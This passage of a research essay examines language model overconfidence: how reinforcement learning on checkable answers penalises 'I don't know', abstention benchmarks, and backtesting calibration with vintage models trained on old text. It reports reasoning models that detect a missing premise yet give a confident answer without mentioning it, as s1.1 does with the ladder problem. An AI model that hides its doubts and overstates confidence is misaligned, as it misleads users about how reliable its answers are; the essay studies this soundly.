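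The results for changes in the instructions come from 100 unedited stories, chosen so that each of the four main verdicts was equally common. In the full set, 56% of verdicts blamed the other person, and those were by far the most stable. The smaller set therefore had a larger share of unstable verdicts, and we can't conclude from the table that instructions matter more than viewpoint. Still, moving the same instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, even though it added no moral evidence.

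### What a flipped verdict shows about confidence

If a change to a story is irrelevant, a model should not have been highly confident in a verdict that flips because of it. Suppose a model blames the narrator in one version and the other person in an equivalent version, with 90% confidence each time. At most one verdict is right, so the model's confidence should have averaged no more than 50%.

The same reasoning limits how confident a model should be across a whole set of verdicts, even without an answer key. Retelling the stories changed 24.3% of the verdicts. If the retelling didn't affect who was at fault, at least one verdict in each changed pair was wrong, so at least 12% of all the verdicts from both tellings were wrong. A model that stated an average confidence above 88% would have been overconfident. Its accuracy could be well below 88%, because this limit assumes that every unchanged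 verdict was right.

Variation across repeated runs partly predicts which verdicts will flip. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the stories 15 times and divided the entropy of the verdicts by its maximum to give a score from 0 to 1. This score's correlation with the rate of flipping ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. At a score of 0.4, roughly a 65–35 split between two verdicts, the expected rate of flipping was 35–55%. Where a model hardly varied at all, the expected rate was still 15–25%, so sampled confidence alone would have made those verdicts look more stable than they were.

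The models' explanations also gave users no warning that the verdicts could easily change. After a retelling in the third person, the explanations used more words such as "clearly" and fewer such as "perhaps", a shift equal to about one extra confident word in 1,200. If the models had detected how easily their verdicts could change, their wording should have become more tentative.

Reasoning models showed more signs of hesitation in the text they write before they answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined 9,831 of these texts from three models and found that in 46% of them the model checked its conclusion against the facts or reconsidered it. When one model did this on a story, the others did so on the same story 85% of the time, which suggests that the stories prompted it. On stories where this happened under all three sets of instructions, the verdicts agreed across them 38% of the time,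 compared with 76% on stories where it never happened.

These models treat hard cases differently, even though their final verdicts don't show it. The extra reasoning didn't make the verdicts stable, as 19% still changed in a test that included a fourth reasoning model.

### Does a forced choice reveal a view or create one?

Forcing people to choose can reveal a real preference but hide how weak it is. On one pair in the 2020 kidney study, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose (90%) picked the same patient. Of the 62 who could flip a coin instead, most (35) did so, while 22 chose that patient and five chose the other.

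There is evidence that the answer format can change a model's verdict as well as reveal it. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models a story with no instructions, 21% of the replies contained no verdict. The share blaming the narrator alone was 9%, compared with 38% under forced choice. Even if every missing verdict would have blamed the narrator, that would explain only 21 points of the 29-point difference. The other 8 points or so must come from replies that gave a different verdict.

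Part of that shift may come from how the researchers classified the replies. They used another model to sort the free-form advice into verdicts, and two people who sorted a sample agreed with each other only 66% of the time. The two people agreed 89% of the time on the simpler question of whether the narrator was at fault, so the direction of the shift is more trustworthy than its exact size.

Without instructions, the models tended to reassure the narrator and offer practical advice. The forced verdict may be closer to a model's real assessment, because a model that has learned to please users may leave out criticism in ordinary conversation and give it only when prompted for a judgement.

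The same problem arises with newer models in the May 2026 test of moral advice, where models stopped hedging about the morally best jobs when asked to pick an answer. Seven of the ten configurations then ranked work on catastrophic risks from AI as the best or second-best job. This agreement suggests that the models already leaned that way before the request. But the rankings varied even between settings of the same model. Gemini 3 ranked this work first at its "thinking" setting and sixth at its "fast" one, so a user who asked once might have taken either ranking for a settled view.

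The same models answered without such prompting when the tester asked, "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" Eight of the ten configurations put global health first. The difference may arise because calling a job morally best means claiming that the others are worse, while someone can choose a charity without claiming that it is better than every other.

To tell whether an answer reflects a leaning or was created by the question's format, a researcher could ask a model for a choice and a confidence level, then repeat the request in several forms. A model that picks the same job each time at 55% confidence has a weak preference. If the job changes each time but the confidence stays at 90%, the request probably created the view, and the stated confidence is far too high.

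## Does training on mathematics and code make models too decisive elsewhere?

A model that gives flat verdicts on moral questions may have learned to do so from training on mathematics. Companies build reasoning models mainly by training them on problems in subjects such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Every such problem has a right answer, and training rewards the model only for finding it. After enough of this training, a model might treat every question as if it had a known right answer, even an unsettled one such as whether people have free will.

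### How the training rewards guessing

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts at it. A program then compares each final answer, *y*, with the correct one, *y\**. As *RL-ARC* (2026) sets out, the standard reward is

$$R(y, y^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

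In a common version of the method, training makes an attempt more likely in future if it scored above the average for its group, and less likely if it scored below. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, of which two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the two right attempts more likely and the other six less likely, penalizing "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer.

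If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they all score zero, so none is above the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" through problems that the model can sometimes solve. If the model also guesses at questions it has no chance of getting right, it has carried the habit over from those problems.

Let *p* be the model's chance of being right. If it answers, its expected reward is *p*. If it abstains, its reward is 0. So a guess with any chance of success beats "I don't know", even if that chance is one in a thousand. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that many benchmarks score models in the same way, and proposes that they deduct points for errors and state the penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering pays only if

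$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should abstain when its confidence is below 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. An examiner who wants answers only when confidence is above *t* can set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*).

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, but *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, an open-weight model from Google, tended to abstain below about 39% confidence, although nobody had given it a threshold. It behaved as if a wrong answer lost it 0.39/0.61, or about 0.64 points.

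The reward also encourages a model to give the same answer every time. Suppose the evidence makes one answer 60% likely to be right and another 40% likely. A model that gives the first answer in 60% of runs and the second in 40% will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes its sampled confidence in the first answer, meaning the share of runs in which it gives that answer, towards 100%, even though the evidence supports only 60%.

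The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a model that gets a problem wrong scores zero whether it stated 50% confidence or 99%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes models trained this way as systematically overconfident, and argues that good calibration has to be trained for because rewarding correctness doesn't produce it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, also report that the training makes models far too confident in their wrong answers. They argue that the changes that would most improve accuracy conflict with those that would most improve calibration.

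### What reasoning models do with unanswerable questions

These results concern subjects with answer keys. To see whether models know when not to answer, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They counted a response as abstaining if it admitted ignorance, expressed enough uncertainty, pointed out a fault in the question or offered several perspectives. The table shows the six kinds of question and how often Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without reasoning training, abstained on each:

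| Kind of question | Example | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |
| Out of date | What is a current TV series' audience score? | 95% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | 73% |
| Missing information | How fast is a ladder of unstated length sliding? | 69% |
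| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the tournament? | 82% |

Reasoning training appeared to make models much worse at abstaining when a question called for it. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of such questions, but a version that had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1 abstained on 46%. Qwen 2.5 32B abstained on 71%, and s1.1, a reasoning model built on it, abstained on 43%. The average fall was 24 percentage points.

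That average comes from only these two pairs of models. Developers trained both reasoning models to imitate examples of reasoning, rather than directly with reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues also added the words "Final Answer:" after s1.1's reasoning, which may have made it more likely to give an answer.

Tülu 3, a family of open models, allows a more direct test, because its developers released a version after each stage of training. The table shows how often each version abstained when it should have:

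| Version | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1) | 44% | 49% |
| After imitating example answers | 43% | 57% |
| After preference training | 53% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 51% | 66% |

Reinforcement learning lowered these models' scores by only one or two points. A longer run might have lowered them more, but most of the 24-point fall in the other models probably has another cause, such as the reasoning they imitated. Tülu's figures may also make it look better than it is, because its training data included examples from one of the benchmark's sources.

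The results for the subjective group, which includes controversial topics and moral dilemmas, are the most relevant to contested questions. Even Qwen 2.5 32B, the best model overall, had trouble with these questions, and its results varied between datasets. The 24-point average covers every kind of question, so it isn't an estimate of how reasoning training affects answers about ethics.

The scoring also suits ethics less well than arithmetic. A model gets credit for abstaining if it says that a moral question has no single objective answer. But that is a firm answer to a contested question, and moral realists might well reject it. A model could therefore do well on this part of the benchmark by being dogmatic about the nature of ethics.

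### Doubts that don't reach the answer

The reasoning models often detected that something was wrong. When s1.1 was asked how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall, it wrote that the problem didn't give the ladder's length. It then tried several lengths, assumed that option B was correct, and looked for numbers that would produce it. It gave B as its final answer without mentioning the missing length.

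Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the models' reasoning than in their final answers. Some of these may not reflect uncertainty, since s1.1's developers designed it to write "Wait" and criticise itself at length. When the judge took the reasoning into account, it also counted models as abstaining on more questions that had answers.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, measured the gap between doubt and answer more directly. They removed a necessary number from 582 school mathematics problems, and counted how often models declined to answer or asked for the missing information. For some of the reasoning models, they also checked whether the model had suspected along the way that the problem was unsolvable:

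| Model | Reasoning model? | Suspected a problem | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | – | 55.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | No | – | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | – | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | No | – | 44.0% |
| o3-mini | Yes | – | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| s1.1 | Yes | 100% | 16.0% |

DeepSeek R1 usually suspected the gap in a problem by about the second step of its reasoning. It still went on to write more than 3,000 tokens on average, compared with about 1,200 for the intact problems, and usually gave an answer anyway. So its failure was mostly that it didn't act on its doubts. That would matter for contested questions too, because a user who reads only the final answer never sees those doubts.

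The exception is OpenAI's o1, which declined to answer slightly more often than any of the five non-reasoning models in the study. On harder competition problems it declined only 30.8% of the time, still more often than four of those five models. So reasoning training doesn't have to destroy the ability to abstain, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1's training to explain why o1 is different.

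Models can also learn this habit by imitation. Fan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, with no reward for correct answers at this stage. The model then wrote much longer answers and abstained less. This may help explain why the two models trained by imitation in AbstentionBench did so much worse than Tülu.

### Does longer reasoning make a model surer?

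A model might become too confident simply because it reasons for longer. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer questions with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning and state their confidence each time. On questions a model got wrong at all three levels, going from low to high reasoning raised calibration error by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

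If every answer in a group is wrong, accuracy is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. o3-mini therefore became 7 points more confident, on average, in answers that were all wrong. But selecting only questions that a model got wrong exaggerates its overconfidence, as with Humanity's Last Exam.

More reasoning improved calibration on average. It helped most on graduate-level science, where accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks obscure factual questions, accuracy barely rose and calibration error grew. This makes sense because a model can work out the answer to a physics problem, but not a fact it never learned.

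Philosophy may be more like SimpleQA in this respect. If further reasoning about free will produces more arguments without making the verdict more likely to be true, a model's confidence should stay about the same. But we can't tell which pattern philosophy follows without an answer key, and these results concern the length of reasoning, not the training that produced it.

### Does the habit spread beyond mathematics?

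Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that teaching models when to abstain would remedy several failures of AI systems. Four prominent benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, so developers who compete on them have little reason to build models that decline. Ravikumar also cites an index that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on it, and the other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

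The strongest evidence in the paper comes from an experiment in which Yin and colleagues trained models on school mathematics problems that involved no software tools. The models then became more likely to invoke tools that weren't available. Ravikumar infers that the training had taught them always to produce something. However, the same failure also increased when the researchers used a prompt to switch on a model's reasoning, without further training. A missing reward doesn't explain that increase unless earlier training had already linked reasoning to the habit of always producing something.

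The other two findings offer less support. In one, models had to rewrite sensitive passages, and larger models produced careful alternatives while smaller ones just cut the text. The other is a theorem about idealised systems that reason consistently, and Ravikumar doesn't claim that current models meet its conditions. Even if learning to abstain would help in all three cases, they could have different causes. The paper reports no new experiments.

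Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, provide better evidence because they tested models before and after the training. They trained four small open models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. In the basic version, every problem had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward. After training, all four models gave it much less often, with drops of more than 80% in some cases.

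The change also affected answers to questions outside mathematics. On SelfAware, which includes questions such as where all aliens are located, the four models replied "I don't know" between 1% and 16% of the time after training. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the models gave that reply between 35% and 99% of the time. All the training problems were still mathematical, so both the tendency to answer and the tendency to say "I don't know" had spread from mathematics to other subjects.

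A model that says "I don't know" to 99% of unanswerable questions may have learned to say it too readily. SelfAware also can't show how the models would treat a question on which informed people disagree, because it mixes several kinds of unanswerable question without labeling them by kind. Kirichenko and colleagues left it out of their benchmark for that reason.

A model should also respond differently to a missing number than to a contested question. If a problem omits the ladder's length, anyone can verify that no answer follows, and a model that gives one has made a mistake. Newcomb's problem supplies everything the player needs to know, and a model may reasonably recommend taking only box B while stating 60% confidence. A model that never says "I don't know" could still do this well. An abstention rate doesn't show whether the training raises credences or removes hedges, which we would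 need to know for contested questions.

### Comparisons on questions that divide people

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this by testing whether models can predict when people will disagree. The models had to estimate what share of people would call a post hateful, see a certain kind of emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot response to another. The study compared DeepSeek's reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models.

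On items where at least a third of people took the minority view, the reasoning models' predictions were closer to the real split in only 18% of comparisons. On randomly chosen items, which included many that people agreed on, they were closer in 62%. We would expect this if reasoning models make more extreme predictions. A prediction of 90% is only 10 points off when everyone agrees, but 30 points off when people split 60–40. A prediction of 70% is 30 points off in the first case and 10 in the second.

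Step-by-step reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, since it brought the ordinary models' predictions on the divisive items closer to the real split in 70% of comparisons. The training is a more likely cause, though most of these reasoning models were again trained to imitate DeepSeek R1. A model that underestimates disagreement about hate speech may also underestimate disagreement among philosophers, but Ni and colleagues didn't test philosophical questions or ask for the models' own credences.

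Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, did put a philosophical question to both kinds of model. The table shows how often each model gave no clear answer when asked whether the user should pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, or push someone off a bridge to stop it (the footbridge case). Each model answered each question 100 times:

| Model | Reasoning model? | Trolley | Footbridge |
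|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 69% | almost never |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 0% | almost never |
| o3-mini | Yes | 0% | 86% |
| o3 | Yes | 14% | 55% |

On the trolley problem, the reasoning models were much more decisive than GPT-4o, but no more so than GPT-4o mini. On the footbridge case, where the conflict between reasons is sharper, they were less decisive than GPT-4o. Their refusals may not reflect moral doubt, however, since o3-mini never refused when the prompt described the case instead of naming it. With that wording, it favoured pushing in 71% of its answers, whereas GPT-4o opposed pushing at least 97% of the time with either wording. So the reasoning models were less consistent in this case as well as less willing to answer.

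GPT-4o's answers also changed while its version stayed the same. Given the same prompt, it favoured pulling the lever in 30% of its answers on 5 March 2026 and in 14% nine days later. A difference of that size between a reasoning model and an ordinary one could therefore come from something other than training.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on and off (or nearly off). Switching it on changed only 1% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. With reasoning off, the models disagreed about 21 of the scenarios. On those 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed, and this rose to 6.7 with reasoning on.

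That rise is weak evidence that reasoning makes models converge. Madur chose the 21 scenarios based on the answers given with reasoning off, so disagreements that were partly due to chance would tend to shrink in a second round even without reasoning. The models had all agreed on the other 79, so agreement there could only fall, and it did on four. Over the whole set, pairs of models agreed roughly 90% of the time with reasoning off and 91% with it on. The amount of reasoning also varied widely, from an average of 33 tokens (a sentence or two) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen.

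Madur's comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because all five models had already had it and its effects were present whether or not reasoning was switched on. Each model also rated its confidence from 1 to 5. These ratings would be more direct evidence about overconfidence than the verdicts are, but Madur released them without analysing how reasoning affected them.

Some results from other studies count against the idea that reasoning training makes models dogmatic. In tests by He and colleagues, DeepSeek R1's opinions on value-laden questions became less entrenched than those of DeepSeek V3, which shares its base model. The reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied often checked or reconsidered their moral verdicts before giving them.

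### Other possible causes of decisiveness

Human raters may contribute more to overconfidence than training on mathematics and code does. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who compare responses often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so preference training can reward a model for sounding sure. Preference training predates the current reasoning models. Mei and colleagues point out that GPT-4, before its training on human feedback, was better calibrated than current reasoning models are.

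But preference training doesn't always make models more decisive. Tülu's versions abstained about 10 points more often after preference training, perhaps because the raters or the examples favoured admitting ignorance. Companies may also use it to make models cautious about politics and religion. The same model could then be evasive about abortion and too sure about Newcomb's problem, which few raters have strong feelings about.

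Forcing a choice can also make a model's answers decisive, and Himmelreich used prompts that required a yes or no. If a model hedges when it can answer freely, training in mathematics isn't needed to explain its firm answers on a survey.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would compare the same model's confidence on contested philosophical questions before and after reinforcement learning on only mathematics and code. There is fairly strong evidence that this training discourages models from answering "I don't know", and some of the effect clearly extends to other subjects. It is a plausible guess that the training also makes models overconfident about free will or ethics.

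Researchers could start by comparing the public versions of Tülu 3 from before and after its final training stage. They could ask each version about Newcomb's problem many times, sometimes in free conversation and sometimes by requesting a credence in each answer. A third version could get the same mathematical training, but with some reward for saying "I don't know" on unanswerable problems. If the version from after the final stage became surer that the player should take only box B, and the third version didn't, the lack of that reward would be the likely cause.

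## Can confidence be tested on disputes that were later settled?

Comparing versions of Tülu 3 could show that training in mathematics makes a model more confident about Newcomb's problem, but not that the model has become too confident, because the problem still has no settled answer. Some older disputes were later settled. In 1930 geologists disagreed about whether continents move, and by the end of the 1960s nearly all of them accepted that they do. If we had a model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier, we could ask how confident it was that continents move and then score its reply.

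This would be a backtest, which tests a method on past cases whose outcomes are known now but were hidden from it. Investors test trading rules this way on old share prices. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, proposed backtests for language models in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. A vintage model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. Evans mainly had forecasting and invention in mind. For example, a model trained only on text from before 2020 could try to forecast the course of the pandemic as the early evidence came in. The same method could test a model's confidence on disputes that were settled after its chosen date.

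### How a backtest would work

Researchers would begin by choosing a date and listing claims that informed people disagreed about at the time. They would then ask a model with no later knowledge for its credence in each claim. Finally, they would look up what specialists now agree on and calculate the Brier score, the mean squared gap between credence and outcome. The credences in this example are invented:

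| Claim, open in 1930 | Credence | Later verdict | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continents have moved long distances | 0.3 | True | 0.49 |
| Genes are made of protein | 0.6 | False | 0.36 |
| A mechanical method can decide whether any formula of logic is provable | 0.4 | False | 0.16 |
| Atomic nuclei contain uncharged particles about as heavy as protons | 0.8 | True | 0.04 |

The Brier score is 1.05/4, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by answering 0.5 every time. The model favoured the correct side on two of the four claims, with an average confidence of 67.5% in the side it favoured, so it was overconfident by 17.5 percentage points. A model that favoured the same sides with 95% confidence each time would score 0.45 and be overconfident by 45 points.

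Four claims are far too few for a test. If one of the two misses had come out the other way, the first model would have looked underconfident by 7.5 points. Measuring overconfidence to within 10 points takes roughly 84 independent questions for a model that is right about 70% of the time, and more if the questions are related.

The researchers would also need to know what specialists thought at the time. If most geologists of 1930 rejected the idea that continents move and the model gave it a credence of 0.1, the model's poor score might only mean that it had followed overconfident geologists. That result would still help show how far a model should trust the majority of experts.

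### Models that stop in the past

Several teams have trained vintage models from scratch:

| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | about 4 billion | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 80 billion |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | about 1900 | 22 billion |

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest of these, Talkie, in *Introducing talkie*. They also built a "modern twin", a model with the same design and amount of computation that learned from the present-day web. Comparing the two helps separate the effects of old text from those of a small model. The twin does better on standard tests, but about half of the gap disappears when the researchers leave out questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

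*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM and reports a test in which it and other vintage models had to explain historical events and give the year. On events from before each model's cutoff, Talkie gave a correct explanation and year 34.5% of the time, TypewriterLM 6.2% and GPT-1900 5.6%. This is a problem for a backtest, because a model that has learned little about a dispute can't give an informed credence on it. A credence of 0.5 from TypewriterLM might reflect a balance of arguments or only how little the model had learned about them.

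*History LLMs*, by the economic historians Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes the wider project behind their model Ranke-4B. Because the model's versions have different cutoffs, researchers could run a backtest by asking the 1913 and 1946 versions about the same dispute and seeing whether their credences moved towards the eventual answer as evidence accumulated.

### What vintage models have shown so far

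Most of the published tests measure how much later events surprise a model. A description surprises a model if the model gives its wording a low probability:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length of the description in bytes}}$$

Levine and colleagues gave Talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more surprising to the model, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s, after which the surprise levelled off. Luo and colleagues tested several vintage models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia and found a similar rise around the models' cutoffs. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary modern model, showed no such rise.

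Surprise can reflect unfamiliar wording as well as disbelief. A sentence about a television broadcast could score as surprising for a model with a 1913 cutoff because the word is new to it, even if the model would have rated such a device likely. The measure also depends on which sources the model was trained on. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, built a classical Chinese model with an intended cutoff of 1840. Its surprise, relative to a modern model's, rose gradually for events after the 1770s instead of jumping at 1840. Liu also compared two smaller models, one of which was trained on additional court records from later years. Their surprise began to diverge for events of the 1820s, where the added records start.

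To get a credence instead, researchers could put a yes-or-no question to the model and compare the probabilities of the two answers:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "no" has 0.07, the credence in "yes" is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.07) = 0.3. But a model that has only learned to continue old text may be predicting what a writer of the time would have written next, which may not be its own assessment of the evidence.

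GPT-1900's training task is closer to weighing evidence in a dispute. Its developer, Michael Hla, trained it with reinforcement learning on experimental results that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model has to work out why the old physics fails. The page for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists a score of 0.58 on a physics test and recommends a later version as the best.

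That score is hard to use as evidence about calibration, because whoever chose the training problems knew that the old theory failed on all of them. A physicist in 1900 couldn't assume this, since many odd results turn out to be errors in the apparatus. A model that learned to reject the accepted theory whenever it sees an anomaly would do well on these problems but badly on a fair mixture of real and false anomalies.

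*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Brier score for Talkie, but for a different task: answering questions as writers of 1831 to 1930 would have done. Talkie scored best among the open-weight models, which were measured on the probabilities they gave to real and false period answers. Its score was 0.157, against 0.163 for its modern twin. The correct answer in this test is what someone wrote at the time, so a model would do well by confidently repeating a period mistake.

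Underwood and colleagues also included 62 questions that called for a model to express uncertainty or decline, because nobody at the time could have known the answer. These are close to what a backtest needs, but the researchers combined the results with those from questions of knowledge and inference. The conversational version of Talkie scored only 22.6% on the combined set when it had to write its own answers, so a percentage it stated in conversation might mean very little.

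No published study appears to have asked a vintage model for its credences on disputes that were open at its cutoff and scored those credences against how the disputes were settled.

### How the future gets into old text

A backtest is fair only if the answers are missing from the model's training data, which is hard to ensure. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that modern documents can carry the wrong date, and that old books often contain later introductions and footnotes. Editors' introductions are an especially bad leak because they are a natural place to say which side of an old dispute turned out to be right.

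Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later information into TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to serial publications. The library's records can date a volume by the year its series began, so much later volumes pass a filter for dates before 1914.

The problem is harder with old Chinese text, because many files have no date. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. The rebuilt collection still contained at least four books from after 1840, and one medical classic still had 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. A search of the text had found this late material, but none of Liu's tests on the finished model revealed it.

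Measured leakage in the English models looks small. Luo and colleagues found that the models could correctly explain at most 0.9% of events after their cutoffs, and at most 0.1% if they also had to give the year. But the questions may miss much of what a model has learned. The basic version of Talkie explained and dated only 2.9% of events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for the version tuned for conversation, though both were trained on the same books. A leaked fact can also affect a model's credence even if the model doesn't recite it. If a few pages of 1960s geology raised Talkie's credence in moving continents from 0.3 to 0.6, the squared gap would fall from 0.49 to 0.16 without any improvement in the model's judgment.

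Some hindsight would remain even if every document had the right date. Evans points out that the records we keep depend on what we care about. If libraries preserved and scanned more books by the winners of a dispute than by the losers, a vintage model would favour the winners' side without being any better at assessing the arguments.

Modern models can also introduce hindsight when they help to turn a vintage model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate Talkie's replies and then trained Talkie further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version trained this way answered in the style of internet lists. Claude could affect how sure Talkie sounds just as strongly. If Claude gave higher ratings to carefully hedged replies, Talkie would have learned to hedge, and a test of its wording would partly measure Claude's preference for hedging.

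Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by building every answer in their training examples from words in a passage written before 1914, though Claude wrote many of the questions. Researchers could also skip the conversational version and read credences from the base model's probabilities, but they wouldn't know whether those probabilities reflect a judgement.

GPT-1900 has both kinds of problem. According to the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of the model includes some text from after 1900. The physics models also used texts from as late as 1904. In December 1900, Max Planck proposed that energy comes in fixed amounts, so these texts may contain the first part of the answer to one of the test's puzzles.

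One variant, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, would be unsuitable for a moral backtest, which would measure how confident a model of 1900 was in the views of its time. The developer tuned this variant on 32,489 conversations after removing strong opinions, political positions and "period-inappropriate moral judgments". That is reasonable for a model meant to discuss physics, but it taught the model to keep such views out of its answers. If the model expressed little confidence about whether women should vote, we couldn't tell whether that came from the old books or from the filter.

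### Why not tell a current model to forget?

Telling a current model to answer as if it were 1930 would be much easier. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of instruction on nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. Some of the events happened before every model's cutoff, and the rest happened after all of them. The models did better on the events they could have read about. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores.

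Li and colleagues tested whether the later questions were just harder by comparing two models with different cutoffs. Questions about the last quarter of 2024 fell before DeepSeek V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither model could have seen, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. So DeepSeek's advantage on the 2024 questions probably came from memory.

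The models' written reasoning rarely showed this. Under the instruction, 98.8% of the reasoning models' texts contained no reference to later events, yet these models had larger gaps than the others. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business but only 33% for politics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. If so, the outcome of a famous scientific dispute, which textbooks widely report, would be among the hardest to suppress.

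*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes a similar weakness. Three models gave suitably outdated answers about 82.5% of the time when the question was directly about a later fact, but only 19.2% of the time when a later event had affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to act as if its knowledge ended in 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics to take place in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them. On these indirect questions, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek V3. This seems to conflict with the larger gaps that Li and colleagues found for reasoning models, but a model may be able to pick the outdated answer from two options even if its memory of later events still affects the probabilities it gives.

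Better instructions help models keep to a pretended cutoff. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B whether various historical events had ever happened, with pretended cutoffs up to nine years before each event, these instructions raised its success rate from 72% to 89.5%. The model still failed about one time in ten on plain yes-or-no questions, and a credence can be wrong in subtler ways.

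Some evidence suggests that memory matters less than this implies. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that, for every Claude model tested, average Brier scores on prediction-market questions from before and after the model's cutoff were within 0.03 of each other. But the models predicted prominent events well only when they could have memorised the outcome, and nearly all the disputes in a backtest would be prominent.

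### Conjectures settled in 2026

Researchers can fairly test a current model on a question that was settled after the model's training ended. Two famous problems in mathematics and computer science now meet that condition for many models. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as solving the problem exactly. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which was roughly the claim that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also the same as that sphere for the purposes of calculus.

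Researchers could ask models with earlier cutoffs, such as GPT-5.1, how likely each conjecture is to be true. They would switch off web search, ask in separate sessions and vary the wording. No study seems to have used this design yet. Khaitan and colleagues asked a model how likely it was to solve open conjectures, not how likely the conjectures were to be true.

Because one conjecture turned out true and the other false, a model that gave both the same credence *p* would have a Brier score of

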